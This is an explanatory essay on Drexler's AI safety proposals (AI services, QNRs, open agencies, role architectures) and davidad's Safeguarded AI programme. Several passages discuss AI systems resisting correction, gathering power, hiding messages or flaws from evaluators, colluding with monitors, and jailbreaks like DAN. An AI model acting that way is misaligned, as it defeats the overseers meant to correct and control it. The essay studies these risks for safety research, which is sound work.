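Drexler recommended that oracles offer several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, because people often have no consistent utility function for an oracle to maximise. An option belongs on the list if no other is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The client can then choose between, say, a cheap plan and a safe one.

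Drexler's strongest doubt was about the market, where he expected competition to favour manipulative systems unless something counteracted it. If developers succeed by attracting users, the oracles that spread may be those with the most appealing advice, just as false news can attract more attention than true news. In 2023 he commented that the situation this argument concerned had not yet arisen.

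### Models of approval, human choice and prepared defences

Several of these arguments depend on being able to recognise harmful side effects or perverse plans. Drexler suggested that machine learning could do this by predicting what people approve of. He drew on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that nearly everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. News, novels, court records, advice columns and films could serve as training material. Volunteers could also try to fool the model with difficult cases, and developers could retrain it on its mistakes.

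A model of human approval predicts how people would judge an event, not whether it will happen. It could flag a plan to cure cancer that included kidnapping experimental subjects, but it would miss a side effect that the planner had not foreseen. Drexler thought that approval might be fairly easy to model for self-driving cars and intractable for tasks that broadly affect human affairs, where people disagree about what they want.

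In his 2023 review he wrote of this proposal, "This has happened." Language models could predict that people would object to having the world turned into paperclips or to being made happy by forced brain surgery. He added that "most AI nightmares involve felonies", so it would help if AI systems consulted the law. But he was describing a system that at least tries to serve people. A hostile system could use the same predictions to work out what to conceal. Even a well-meaning planner could go wrong if it searched millions of plans for the one with the highest predicted approval, because the search would tend to find plans for which the prediction is wrong.

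Drexler also argued that people could keep control of important decisions without losing much. He expected them to hand over control of tactical actions to AI systems in areas such as missile guidance and high-speed trading, where a slow decision can be a losing one. Strategic choices play out over months or years, and their quality matters more than their speed. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry could choose from a short list by instinct. A strategy can also include rapid responses. American planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler expected senior leaders to keep their authority unless somebody removed them by force.

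Choosing from a list of options may give people less control than it appears to, because whoever draws up the list can determine most of the outcome, especially if the person choosing cannot judge the options independently. Drexler's proposal also lets people approve strategies that leave AI systems great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances, when control matters most. His claim that leaders would gain little by giving up more control is a prediction about how they will compete with one another, and critics disputed it.

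Finally, Drexler considered how the world could be safe even if somebody built a superintelligent agent with hostile goals. Bostrom had written that such an agent might have "superpowers" in fields such as hacking or strategy, which he defined as abilities substantially exceeding those of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler replied that an agent could have enormous abilities without having any superpower, if the rest of the world already had comparable AI services.

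He outlined four steps for using those services in defence:

1. AI systems compete in simulations, some designing attacks and others designing defences. The simulations favour the attackers in the kinds of technology they may use, and give the defenders far more resources.
2. Governments or other institutions put the successful defences in place before they need them.
3. Surveillance of physical activity sets an upper limit on what an untrusted actor could do.
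4. Security services use ample resources to block any threat within that limit.

The defenders would not need to know the agent's goals or make them benign. Drexler preferred this approach to building one benevolent agent to run the world. He thought it impossible to define human values in a way everyone would accept, or to build a system people would trust with such power. He also expected powerful opponents to try to stop such a system before it took control.

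The plan requires that capable services come first and that people have time to use them. But in the 2023 review Drexler wrote that general agentic systems might be "more directly accessible than previously thought" and that their development seemed likely. The plan also requires surveillance and enforcement strong enough to restrain any dangerous actor, and Drexler left open who would run them and under what laws. He admitted that his sketch raised more questions than it could explore.

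### The dangers Drexler conceded

Drexler devoted a section of the report to the risks of services that work as intended. A service that benefits one person can threaten another's job, business, privacy or security, and both may have legitimate interests. Other services harm the people who welcome them. Drexler cited games that AI makes more addictive and the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included forming emotional relationships with people and prolonging conversations as much as possible. XiaoIce's task was well defined, and its developers apparently achieved what they wanted. Bounding a service's task offers little protection in such cases, because the task itself causes the harm.

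Services can also help people who mean to do harm. In one example, which Drexler called "unpleasantly realistic", somebody gives a system trained by reinforcement learning full access to the internet, including other AI services, and tells it to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet that a company's shares will fall, then spread false news or crash a power grid to make them fall. This requires only an owner who sets an open-ended goal and ignores the consequences, not a system that rebels against its owner. AI services might help to detect and stop such people, but Drexler gave no reason to think that the defenders would always have the advantage.

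A comprehensive range of services includes developing new AI systems, so it would also make it easier to build the dangerous agents that the services model was meant to make unnecessary. Drexler saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. Many people want to create an artificial general intelligence for its own sake, so he expected somebody to do so unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that earlier services would by then have helped people understand and control such agents.

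The last danger is that agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally from many services. Each service might do its own job while their interactions lead the whole system to gather resources or resist correction. Drexler expected researchers to meet perverse interactions routinely and to learn which designs to avoid. That experience would help most if the early cases were small and visible, but behaviour that builds up slowly across systems with different owners could be hard to notice. Drexler left the conditions for preventing it to future work, in which he wanted engineers to study how to keep collections of services stable and open to inspection, and theorists of agents to study which collections might start to behave like an agent.

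## Quasilinguistic neural representations: a language and memory for machines

A service with a bounded task may still need broad knowledge. A program that helps doctors choose treatments, for example, draws on anatomy, chemistry, statistics and the law on prescriptions. If every such program had to store all the knowledge it needed in its own network, developers would need a large general model for each narrow job. In 2021 Drexler proposed keeping most knowledge outside the individual systems, in a shared store written in a language made for machines. He called the expressions of that language quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs).

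The full report, *QNRs* (2021), runs to 175 pages and cites 371 works. Drexler condensed the case into two pages in *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021) and restated it for AI safety researchers in *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* (2022). He described what researchers might build from existing methods, but had no working QNR system or experimental results.

### Why machines would need their own language

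Drexler started from the role of literacy in human knowledge, which grows because people can read what others have written, judge it, and write something that improves on it. The large language models of 2021 learned from vast amounts of text and wrote fluently, but in his judgement their output did not build up reliable knowledge. He argued that a machine with human-like intellectual competence must also write things worth keeping.

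It could write them in English, but he thought human languages suit neural networks badly. An English sentence is a string of words, and the reader has to work out which words belong together and what each pronoun refers to. Words are also discrete, so training, which improves a network through many slight adjustments, can't move the word "boy" slightly towards "man". It can adjust embeddings this way because their numbers vary continuously. A system is differentiable if you can calculate how a tiny change in any of its numbers would change the error, and Drexler wanted a language that was differentiable throughout.

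Unlike neural networks, which are opaque, many earlier AI programs stored knowledge as explicit symbols that people could read but that captured meaning crudely. Drexler wanted the new language to take its structure from this symbolic tradition and its vocabulary from neural networks.

### A graph with embeddings at its nodes

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. Drexler defined QNRs in words, as "vector-attributed graphs with quasilinguistic semantics". A vector here is simply a list of numbers, such as an embedding. In symbols, a QNR is

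Q = (V, E, x, t)

where *V* is the set of nodes and *E* the set of links, each pointing from one node to another. The function *x* gives every node an embedding of, say, 300 numbers. The function *t* is optional and gives each link a type, such as "agent", or an embedding of its own.

Linguists already write sentences as graphs. In one widely adopted scheme, Abstract Meaning Representation, a sentence becomes a graph with labelled links and a single node as its root, as *QA-Noun* (2025) explains. Consider the sentence "The nurse who treated the boy thinks he has measles." A simplified graph in this style has six nodes and six links:

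| From | Link type | To |
|---|---|---|
| think | thinker | nurse |
| think | content | have |
| treat | agent | nurse |
| treat | patient | boy |
| have | sufferer | boy |
| have | illness | measles |

The word "he" has disappeared because "treat" and "have" both point to the same boy. A tree could not show this directly, since each node in a tree has only one parent. Because the graph makes the reference explicit, a program can read the part about measles without searching the rest of the sentence to find out who has them. But if the translator got the reference wrong and "he" meant the boy's brother, the graph would contain a false statement that looks as definite as a true one.

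The nodes in the table still contain words. To make the graph a QNR, a translator would replace each word with an embedding. The embedding for "boy" could then describe this particular boy, including his appearance. Drexler used faces to show how much a vector can convey. About a hundred numbers can specify how a face differs from all others, which would be very hard to do in words. QNRs also don't have to resemble sentences. Drexler also gave the example of a graph of the proteins in yeast cells, with an embedding for each protein and a link between any two that interact.

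A reader of Drexler's 2022 post asked for a brief mathematical definition, because he could not see how Drexler had defined a syntax that generalised both logic and natural language. The formula above covers only the easy part of the question, since it also fits a road map with coordinates at each junction, which is not a language. "Quasilinguistic semantics" has to exclude the road map, and it concerns whether systems can state things with the graphs, combine them into larger statements and draw conclusions. Drexler saw no sharp boundary and thought QNRs were arguably already in use. That made the proposal more plausible, since it required no leap from existing methods, but it also made it harder to say what would count as building a QNR.

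### What greater expressiveness proves

Drexler claimed that QNRs can be strictly more expressive than natural language, meaning that they can represent everything it can and other things besides. The argument has four steps:

1. Give every word its own vector, so that a program can recover the word from the vector.
2. Every syntax tree is already a graph.
3. Any sentence, together with its syntax, therefore has a QNR from which a program can recover it.
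4. Some QNRs match no sentence in this way. A vector may lie between those of two words, and a graph may contain a loop.

The argument is sound if we compare the two media part by part, words with vectors and trees with graphs, but weaker if we compare everything that people could encode in them at any length. A computer stores a QNR as a finite string of digits, and somebody could write the same digits out in English. The text would contain the same information, though no human reader would learn anything from it. The advantage of QNRs is therefore that they express certain things more directly and conveniently.

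Drexler distinguished this argument from the stronger claim that QNRs could strongly outperform natural languages in practice, which he left to the long report. The stronger claim does not follow from the weaker one. As he and Miller had observed of programming languages, what a language can do in theory is a poor guide to how well it serves a given purpose.

For QNRs to succeed, training would have to find good graphs among a huge number of useless ones, and systems built by different organisations would have to give the vectors the same meanings. QNRs would also have to compete with English and other human languages, which already have large bodies of writing and let people check what a machine writes. And a network could learn to fill its graphs with the equivalents of ordinary words, in which case developers would gain nothing from the extra effort of using a richer medium.

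### Combining statements on a soft lattice

A store of knowledge becomes more useful if programs can combine its entries. Drexler based his approach to combining them on unification, an operation from logic that merges two incomplete statements into one that satisfies both. "The nurse treated somebody" and "somebody treated the boy" unify to "the nurse treated the boy" if both describe the same event. The reverse operation, anti-unification, finds the most specific statement that covers both inputs. "The nurse treated the boy" and "the nurse treated the girl" generalise to "the nurse treated somebody", or to "the nurse treated a child" if the vocabulary allows it.

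Both operations make sense on a lattice. This is a collection of items ordered from specific to general, in which any two items have exactly one best combination and one best generalisation. Number ranges make a simple illustration. For the ranges *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, the rules are

unify: from max(a, c) to min(b, d)

generalise: from min(a, c) to max(b, d)

Suppose two medical records describe the same boy. One gives his age as 2–6 and doesn't name his illness, and the other gives his age as 4–9 and his illness as measles.

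| | Age | Illness |
|---|---|---|
| First record | 2–6 | any |
| Second record | 4–9 | measles |
| Unified | 4–6 | measles |
| Generalised | 2–9 | any |

The unified record contains more information than either original. The generalised one contains less, but a program could generalise the records of many patients to find what they have in common.

If the first record gave the age as 2–3, the two ranges would not overlap. The rule would then produce a range from 4 to 3, which contains no numbers, and the program would detect that the records contradict each other. The empty range would not show which record is wrong, or whether the records describe two different boys. Generalising the same records would still give 2–9, including ages between 3 and 4 that neither record allows. A program that kept only the generalisation could not detect the conflict.

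Hard rules of this kind are brittle. If one record gives an age of 2–3.9 and the other 4–9, a small rounding error may be the only problem. A soft lattice replaces yes or no with a degree of fit. In one possible version, the fit is 1 when the ranges overlap, and otherwise

fit = e^(−gap)

A gap of 0.1 years gives a fit of 0.90, so the program might merge the records and note some doubt. A gap of 2 years gives a fit of 0.14, so the program would flag a contradiction. Drexler expected measures of similarity between embeddings to replace logic's strict test of equality. He also expected an unknown in a statement to become a partly constrained value that later information could narrow, as the second record narrowed the boy's age.

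Ordinary embeddings don't support these operations because each embedding is a single point, and two points either coincide or don't overlap at all. A network could give each concept a lower and an upper limit in every dimension, which turns the point into a box. Even then, two 300-dimensional boxes overlap only if they overlap in every dimension, so one badly learned dimension could make compatible statements look contradictory. This is another reason to want soft matching.

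The network would have to learn representations that behave like a lattice, and Drexler proposed training it with "auxiliary lattice loss functions". A loss function measures the error that training is meant to reduce. A lattice loss could penalise the network whenever its operations break a rule that holds on every lattice. One such rule is that generalising A with B, and then unifying the result with A, must give A again. In the example, 2–6 and 4–9 generalise to 2–9, and unifying 2–9 with 2–6 gives 2–6. Passing such tests would show that the operations are consistent with each other, but a network could pass them and still misinterpret its graphs.

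### Training without a textbook of graphs

Nobody has a large library of sentences paired with correct QNRs, so developers could not train a translator simply by showing it the right answers. Drexler proposed making the graph an intermediate stage between two texts:

text → encoder → QNR → decoder → text

One network, the encoder, turns a passage into a graph, and another, the decoder, turns the graph back into text. In the simplest training task, the decoder has to reproduce the original passage. If "the nurse treated the boy" comes back as "the boy treated the nurse", the program adjusts both networks to reduce the error. Nobody needs to specify the graph. Other tasks require the output to be a translation, which makes the encoder less likely to copy the English words instead of recording what they mean.

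The encoder could still pack the meaning of the whole sentence into the embedding of a single node and leave the rest of the graph empty. The decoder would recover the text perfectly, but developers would have an ordinary opaque embedding and a graph that served no purpose. To discourage this, Drexler suggested developing architectures with a bias towards language-like graphs. He thought researchers could start from graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph, and Transformers, the networks behind most large language models. A standard Transformer lets every word in a passage draw on every other, so in effect it already works on a graph in which all the words are linked.

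Links are harder to train than embeddings because a link is either there or not. A common solution is to give every possible link a strength between 0 and 1 during training, so that it can be adjusted in small steps, and to keep only the strong links afterwards.

Drexler also proposed training networks on a version of the cloze test, in which a pupil fills in a missing word. Language models already learn from such exercises on text. In his version, a program would remove a unit of meaning from a graph, and the network would predict the unit's embedding. The unit could be a single concept or something larger, such as a step in an argument. Drexler hoped that networks would learn to reason about abstractions this way.

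Suppose that each concept has two numbers, one for how closely it relates to illness and one for how contagious it is. Measles is at (0.9, 0.8), chickenpox at (0.8, 0.8) and trousers at (0.1, 0). The program removes "measles" from the graph of the nurse's opinion, and the loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the missing embedding:

- predicting chickenpox: (0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.8)² = 0.01
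- predicting trousers: (0.9 − 0.1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 1.28

The network receives credit for having nearly the right idea, whereas a test of the exact word would count both answers as wrong. But a near miss can matter, as it would if a doctor treated measles and chickenpox as almost the same disease. A system trained on similarity would need other exercises to learn which small differences have large consequences.

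### Writing and searching a shared store

With a working encoder, developers could translate existing text into graphs and collect them in a QNR corpus, a large shared store that many systems could search and extend. Drexler compared two figures to show that this was feasible at scale. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its main language model of 2020, on about 300 billion words, while Google's translation service processed more than 30 trillion words a year, equivalent to GPT-3's training text in less than four days. But Google's service translated between human languages, so the comparison doesn't show how much translating into QNRs would cost.

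If texts were only translated, the store would contain all their mistakes and gaps. Drexler wanted programs to compare overlapping entries, correct or mark faulty ones, infer missing links and write the results back for others to use. *QNR Prospects* (2022), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, describes the report as an elaboration of chapters 37 to 39 of *Reframing Superintelligence*. In comments on another copy of the review, the reviewer imagined several models of the same book for different uses. One service might answer questions about what the author believes, and another might estimate the reliability of each claim in the book from the reputations of the works it cites.

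Graphs full of embeddings could take up a lot of space. Drexler proposed listing common embeddings in a numbered vocabulary and storing only their numbers. An embedding with 160 values of 16 bits each takes 2,560 bits, whereas a position in a list of a million embeddings takes 20. This loses some precision, because the encoder has to round each meaning to the nearest entry on the list. Drexler also proposed small functions that generate common grammatical structures, so that these don't have to be stored in full every time.

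To find an entry, a program would turn its question into an embedding *q* and compare it with the embedding *k* of each stored item. A usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · k) / (|q| × |k|)

Here *q · k* is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in *q* and *k*, and |*q*| is the length of *q*. A question about childhood infections might have the embedding (0.8, 0.9). Its similarity to measles at (0.9, 0.8) is 0.99, and its similarity to a broken arm at (0.9, 0.1) is 0.74, so the program would fetch the entry on measles. A practical system uses an index to avoid comparing the question with every item. Drexler cited a recommendation system on Taobao, an online marketplace run by the Chinese company Alibaba, that searched about a billion items by their 160-dimensional embeddings.

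Similarity search finds relevant entries, but it is poor at preserving how the parts of a statement relate. A search for "nurse", "boy" and "treat" would not show who treated whom. The links in the graph preserve this information, and a program can follow them once the search has found a starting point. Drexler compared this to human memory, in which one idea brings up another and a person can remember an article after a single reading. Adding a graph to the store would likewise take one operation and no retraining. According to the abstract of *QNRs*, the store would have "characteristics of both literatures and associative memory".

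The arithmetic works only if the question and the stored items use the same embedding space. A commenter on Drexler's post complained that neither it nor the prospectus mentioned drift, the gradual change of meaning in human languages and neural representations. If developers retrained the encoder, the two numbers in the toy example could easily change places, since nothing in the training fixes their order. The new encoder would then put a broken arm at (0.1, 0.9). This vector has a similarity of 0.74 to the old entry for measles and only 0.22 to the old entry for a broken arm, so the program would fetch the wrong one. Developers would have to translate the whole store again, convert between the old and new spaces, or agree on a standard that nobody changes.

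*QNR Prospects* also notes the need for a standard space, though the reviewer did not claim to know how serious an obstacle this was. He had hoped that Wikipedia might add a QNR entry to each widely used page, with volunteers contributing new concepts one at a time. After some searching, he concluded that adding concepts this way would lower quality and that the project would need more central management than Wikipedia usually has.

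### The cost of storing facts in weights

Drexler argued that large language models were an expensive way to store facts. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and a single training run reportedly cost millions of dollars. Such models had absorbed telephone numbers, email addresses and the first 824 digits of π along with grammar. Drexler thought it implausible that adjusting up to a trillion weights was the best way to record the 824th digit. A file can hold that digit in a few bits, and anyone can correct a mistake in it, but nobody knows which weights to change to correct a model. Storing facts outside the model also matters for safety, because Drexler expected people to find an outside store easier to read and correct.

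Drexler wanted to keep skills and common knowledge that a system uses constantly in the network's weights, and to put detailed knowledge that it seldom needs in the store. If a system consulted some part of the store very often, developers could train that part into its network.

Researchers had already begun to divide the work in this way. Drexler cited several systems that searched Wikipedia or other text while answering questions. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had recently described a model with about 7 billion weights that performed comparably to GPT-3, which had 25 times as many, because it could retrieve passages from a very large collection of text. Retrieval took about 10 milliseconds.

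The DeepMind result is good evidence that an outside store can replace many weights, but the store contained ordinary text, so the result is not evidence for QNRs. A developer who wants cheaper models could adopt retrieval and ignore the rest of the proposal. To justify the graphs, Drexler would have to show that they improve on searchable text by enough to be worth the work of translating text into them, and he had no measurements of that.

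*QNR Prospects* also argues that developers of systems like GPT-3 may teach each new version the basics from scratch, whereas new services could build on a QNR corpus that earlier ones had enriched. The reviewer compared the change to the arrival of subroutines in programming, which let programmers write a piece of code once and call it from many places.

### One store for many bounded systems

The connection with AI services is clearest in a reply Drexler wrote to a commenter who had described AI as a single agent with a powerful search algorithm. Drexler called this way of thinking traditional and misguided. Driving, cleaning houses and managing factories require different skills, and learning them does not teach a system quantum physics. He described separate systems that could learn these tasks in parallel and consult a shared store that might hold nearly all human and machine knowledge.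 "There is no 'it' in this story", he wrote. Each system would have enough resources for its own job but not vastly more, and could pass difficult problems to specialised services over a network.

The arrangement also changes how a system learns. A reinforcement-learning agent that has to discover for itself how the world works may need many trials, some of which may do harm. A service with access to the store could read what scientists, historians and carefully isolated experiments have already established. Drexler thought this could be safer and more effective. A household robot, for instance, would not need to mix cleaning products to learn which combinations give off poisonous gas.

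The reviewer went further and asked whether people would need any general-purpose system if the store already held so much general knowledge. He tentatively answered in *QNR Prospects* that they probably would, but that such a system might be simpler and easier to produce than the corpus.

A shared store removes one reason to build a single system that knows everything, but it does not prevent anyone from building a system that can look everything up. A narrow system connected to a full QNR corpus would have access to nearly all the knowledge that Drexler's 2015 proposal withheld from specialists, and he expected the corpus to include planning strategies as well as facts. The corpus's operators could restrict each service to the portions it needs, as with the metered curricula of the earlier proposal, but commercial users would have reason to ask for more. A service with broader access would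 have to be kept safe mainly by the limits on its task.

The store would make the services model more competitive, but it would be just as useful to agents. Drexler's list of its applications includes "agents capable of high-level, well-informed reasoning" about actions, consequences and human preferences. The reviewer expected QNRs to let companies create more value without making software more agent-like, which might remove the need for riskier approaches. He added that QNRs would probably also speed up learning in any agents that people built.

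A shared store also spreads errors. If a thousand services rely on one false entry, they will all make the same mistake, and a service that checks another's work may consult the same entry and miss the error. Separate stores with different origins would reduce this risk but lose some of the savings from sharing.

### Has anyone built one?

Public discussion of QNRs under that name appears to consist of Drexler's texts and responses to them, none of which describes a working system. In 2022 the reviewer thought he could write a toy version in a couple of months, enough to discover the gaps in his understanding, but he had not done so and doubted it would be worth the time. He speculated, without offering evidence, that companies might be developing something similar in secret, or waiting until it was large enough to produce results worth announcing.

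He was also unsure how much of the proposal was new and how much combined ideas that several researchers would have reached anyway. One precursor, which Drexler cites, is a 1668 publication that recommended giving similar concepts similar representations. Systems that match Drexler's description may therefore exist under other names. A commenter on the 2022 post suggested OpenCog Hyperon, a general AI project that Ben Goertzel and colleagues described in 2023, but cited only a general resemblance.

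## Open agencies: dividing planning, judging and acting among AI systems

The broad abilities of language models weakened one of Drexler's older safeguards, the specialisation of each system. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler still divided the work among several systems but no longer relied on their being narrow. He wrote that the open agency model describes "roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", and that a large model of any ability could in principle fill any or all of the roles.

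In an open agency, some AI systems propose plans, others judge them, others carry them out, and others monitor the results. Companies use a similar safeguard when they forbid the employee who approves an invoice from also paying it. Both employees may be able to do both jobs, but separating the jobs means that fraud requires two people.

Language models also gave Drexler a reason to think that planning does not require an agent. He expected better-informed generative models to produce plans the way language models produce text, with people discarding most of them. Writing a plan would not commit a system to carrying it out.

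Drexler did not object to unitary agents for narrow tasks that require quick decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game. He intended open agencies for work that combines many skills over a long time, such as developing a drug or building a factory. People already divide such work among planners, managers and auditors, and he thought merging these jobs into one opaque process would have major drawbacks and do little to simplify the work.

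### Agents and agencies compared

Drexler contrasted the two models on four points. The last column of the table names the safeguard that each contrast depends on.

| | Unitary agent | Open agency | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Internal, and by default include seeking power | People give them to several generative models | Prompts |
| Plans | Internal and possibly unreadable | Independent evaluators compare several plans | Written-out plans |
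| Actions | The agent acts, if necessary against opposition | Various task-oriented agents take small steps | Budgets and deadlines |
| Control | People face a powerful and possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitors help people revise the plans | Independent evaluation |

He then applied the contrast to four standard problems in AI safety. The first is corrigibility, which means accepting correction. An agent may resist a change to its goal because the change would make it less likely to achieve its current goal. A generative planner receives its goal as a prompt, so people can change the goal by writing another prompt. This works only if training has not given the planner stronger goals of its own. A commenter on the post added that organisations made of many parts, from corporations to totalitarian regimes, can also be very hard to redirect. A new prompt does not stop the systems and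 people already carrying out an earlier plan.

Drexler's approach to interpretability relied on one system having to write down its plan before another could carry it out. People can read the plan, with some caveats, and reject it if the explanation is poor. But a reader can understand every instruction in a plan and still miss its purpose. The same commenter argued that, whichever model researchers adopted, they would also need to examine what happened inside the network while it wrote the plan.

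Budgets and deadlines are meant to prevent power seeking by keeping each task bounded. Designers could set the same limits for a unitary agent, as the commenter pointed out, but an open agency adds a separate system or person to control the money. Another reader expected strong pressure for larger budgets within the agency, even if every member meant well. Plans with larger budgets may well look more likely to succeed, so somebody outside the competition between plans has to set the limit.

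The last problem is alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. If one agent is about to become dominant, people may have only one chance to set its goals. In an open agency, people continue to develop and direct many systems and can correct mistakes as they go. Independent evaluators have to find those mistakes while they are still reversible, which assumes that the evaluators do not collude with the systems they judge.

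### Building a factory

Drexler named factory-building as a suitable task but did not work through it. Suppose a company's managers write a request for a battery factory to be built within three years for no more than £400 million. They may add a sketch or the design of an earlier factory. If they forget to limit water pollution, a critic that only compares plans with the request will miss the problem, but one that predicts what people would object to might catch it.

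Several models then propose twenty plans, with different sites and production methods. A bad plan does little harm at this stage because there are nineteen others to choose from. But if all the models learned from the same outdated safety manual, every plan may contain the same hazard.

Other systems check the plans for cost, safety and legality, and look for ways they could fail. One critic finds that a site cannot get enough electricity, and the company drops that plan. Suppose another plan includes an unnecessary network connection, labelled as maintenance access. A security critic may question the connection, but critics that examine only costs and building regulations will let it through.

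The directors choose from the three best plans. They can reject a plan that is cheap but would ruin a nearby village, because they can judge that trade-off themselves. They probably can't judge the network connection, and they never see the plans that the critics removed.

The work proceeds in stages. The company releases money for the foundations first and orders machinery only after an inspection, so if the foundations cost twice the estimate, it can stop or revise the plan. Working in stages limits the damage from errors that appear gradually, but it doesn't help if one step causes irreversible harm, such as a large release of poison.

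Finally, auditors compare invoices, sensor readings and inspection reports with the plan. They can catch a construction system that used cheaper steel, but not if their only evidence is a report written by that system. They will also approve the network connection, because the builders installed what the plan specified. Once the directors approve a harmful provision, every later check against the plan will confirm it.

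### Language models in assigned roles

In *Role Architectures* (March 2023), Drexler applied the idea to existing technology. Microsoft's Bing search had recently produced a hostile persona called Sydney, and users had found a prompt called DAN that got ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions. Drexler thought these systems were vulnerable largely because anybody could ask them for anything. Making a model behave acceptably is much easier in one role, with fixed kinds of input and a limited set of actions. He hoped to use models that "(only) usually" do approximately what people want, by ensuring that little depends on any single proposal, evaluation or action.

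Developers can assign roles through prompts alone, or through further training when the roles differ more. An ordinary program passes each output to the next role. For example, one copy of a model writes a proposal and another copy, with a different prompt, criticises it. An additional check takes computing time rather than a salaried worker, so Drexler expected stronger AI to make elaborate divisions of labour cheaper.

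As in Drexler's 2015 proposal, each task starts with no memory of earlier ones. He noted that writing a long-term plan can be a short task. A model might spend ten minutes on a ten-year plan and then stop, so no system with a ten-year goal has to keep running.

Some work requires memory, for example of earlier engineering designs. But persistent memory could let a system pass information to its successors without anyone noticing, so Drexler wanted its contents kept in a form that people can audit, like the graphs he had proposed in 2021. In a footnote, he described how models might acquire a memory that nobody had designed. If a company lets its model read the internet and people post the model's outputs there, the model could later read them.

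He also answered an objection based on the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple AI methods applied on a large scale have tended to beat complicated ones. According to Drexler, the lesson concerns how developers build models, not how they organise the work that models do, since even a universal model needs different prompts for different jobs. The reply is convincing if developers train a general model first and divide the work afterwards. If they instead train one system on whole projects, it may outperform a system of divided work, and the lesson would then apply to organising work too.

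In *Role Architectures*, Drexler called language models the best case for safety in one respect, because they have no goals of their own, but the worst case in another, because a prompt can so easily elicit dangerous ones. Their training text includes many stories in which an AI tries to take over the world. He warned that training models on human feedback could give them strong and possibly perverse preferences, and most commercial chatbots are trained this way.

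### Slow decisions and persuasive plans

A commenter on the open agency post worried that safe AI might have to defeat hostile AI, and that an agency that waits for people to decide could be too slow to win. The commenter thought it might also be too slow or expensive for many commercial uses. Another reader replied that AI systems could do the evaluating by predicting what people prefer, and that the whole agency could then run in real time with perhaps 10 to 20 times as much hardware. But this gains speed by removing the human decision, and in *Role Architectures* Drexler calls choice "a human function", supported by AI evaluation and explanation.

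Drexler's own texts contain a partial answer. He left fast, narrow tasks to unitary agents, and he had argued in 2019 that strategic decisions allow time for thought and that people can prepare defences in advance. This doesn't cover cases in which the strategy itself has to change within hours, and it doesn't remove the advantage of a competitor who skips the checks. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that protecting the world from dangerous agents might require a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve.

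Another objection is that people control little when they pick a plan from a list. Choosing one of *N* plans conveys at most log₂ *N* bits of information about what the chooser wants, or 3 bits for eight plans. A commenter calculated that even a choice among four billion plans conveys only about 32 bits, or 4 bytes, while a serious plan contains thousands of bytes. Almost all the details therefore come from the planner. The commenter suggested generating plans in pairs and feeding back which of the two is better. Each comparison conveys one bit, so four billion plans would yield two billion bits. Drexler's model already includes some such feedback, because people can give detailed prompts and revise plans as results come in.

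Selection can also favour plans that merely look good. Suppose one plan in a hundred has a hidden flaw that makes it look better than every sound plan. The chance that at least one of *N* plans has such a flaw, and therefore wins, is

1 − 0.99^N

The chance is about 10 per cent with 10 plans and 63 per cent with 100, so asking for more plans makes the outcome worse. If critics expose nine out of ten such flaws, the chance with 100 plans falls to about 10 per cent. The benefit of choosing among many plans therefore depends on how good the critics are.

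Drexler recognised this kind of pressure, and compared AI systems that spread by pleasing people with domesticated plants, which include harmful ones such as tobacco as well as useful ones such as corn. He addressed the risk for plans in response to a reader who worried that AI systems would learn to hide messages in ordinary language. Drexler was willing to let systems communicate in ways people cannot read while they develop and test proposals, but he wanted evaluators to favour proposals with clear explanations that "stand up under scrutiny". This makes vague or evasive plans less likely to be chosen. It offers less protection against a planner that explains its proposal very well but leaves something out, unless the critics have reason to look for what is missing.

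### Davidad's architecture and Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, wanted mathematical proof, whereas Drexler relied on several fallible judges. In December 2022, shortly before Drexler's post, Dalrymple proposed in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* to separate three activities: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time.

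AI services would help people write a world model, a formal description of the relevant parts of reality. People would fully understand this model and could review it piece by piece. Other services would help them state, in the same formal language, which outcomes to avoid. A planner would then search for a policy, a rule that determines what to do in each situation. A separate program, the model checker, would have to prove that the policy meets the safety requirements before anyone used it.

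Since nobody knows exactly how the world works, davidad's world model is a whole set of probability models. The proof has to cover the worst of them. In a simplified form, the requirement is

P_m(harm | policy) ≤ ε for every model *m* in the set

where ε is the highest acceptable risk. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and the set contains three models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
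| Policy A | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.73% |
| Policy B | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.87% |

Policy A has the lower average risk, but the checker rejects it because of the third model. To get a harmful policy approved, a planner would have to make it look safe in every model.

Clever AI systems can speed up the search for a proof, but a false proof will fail the check no matter which system wrote it. The people who run the system therefore have to trust the world model and the definition of harm, but not the planner. One commenter pointed out that any system able to find a suitable policy would put adversarial pressure on the theorem, and so might exploit whatever the model leaves out. Davidad thought people could make the model good enough, and would find out before using the system if his assumptions were wrong.

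In a note of March 2024 he called the draft largely outdated and referred readers to Safeguarded AI, a programme he directed at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He still considered it an open agency architecture. The programme began in mid-2024 and now has £59 million in funding. Its aims were to build a "gatekeeper" that would let powerful AI act only with mathematical safety guarantees, and to win international support for this approach.

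ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad wrote that he had stopped an £18 million competition to choose a team to develop the machine learning because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA also cancelled the next phase of its trials in areas such as energy networks. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of mid-2026, events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Davidad became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

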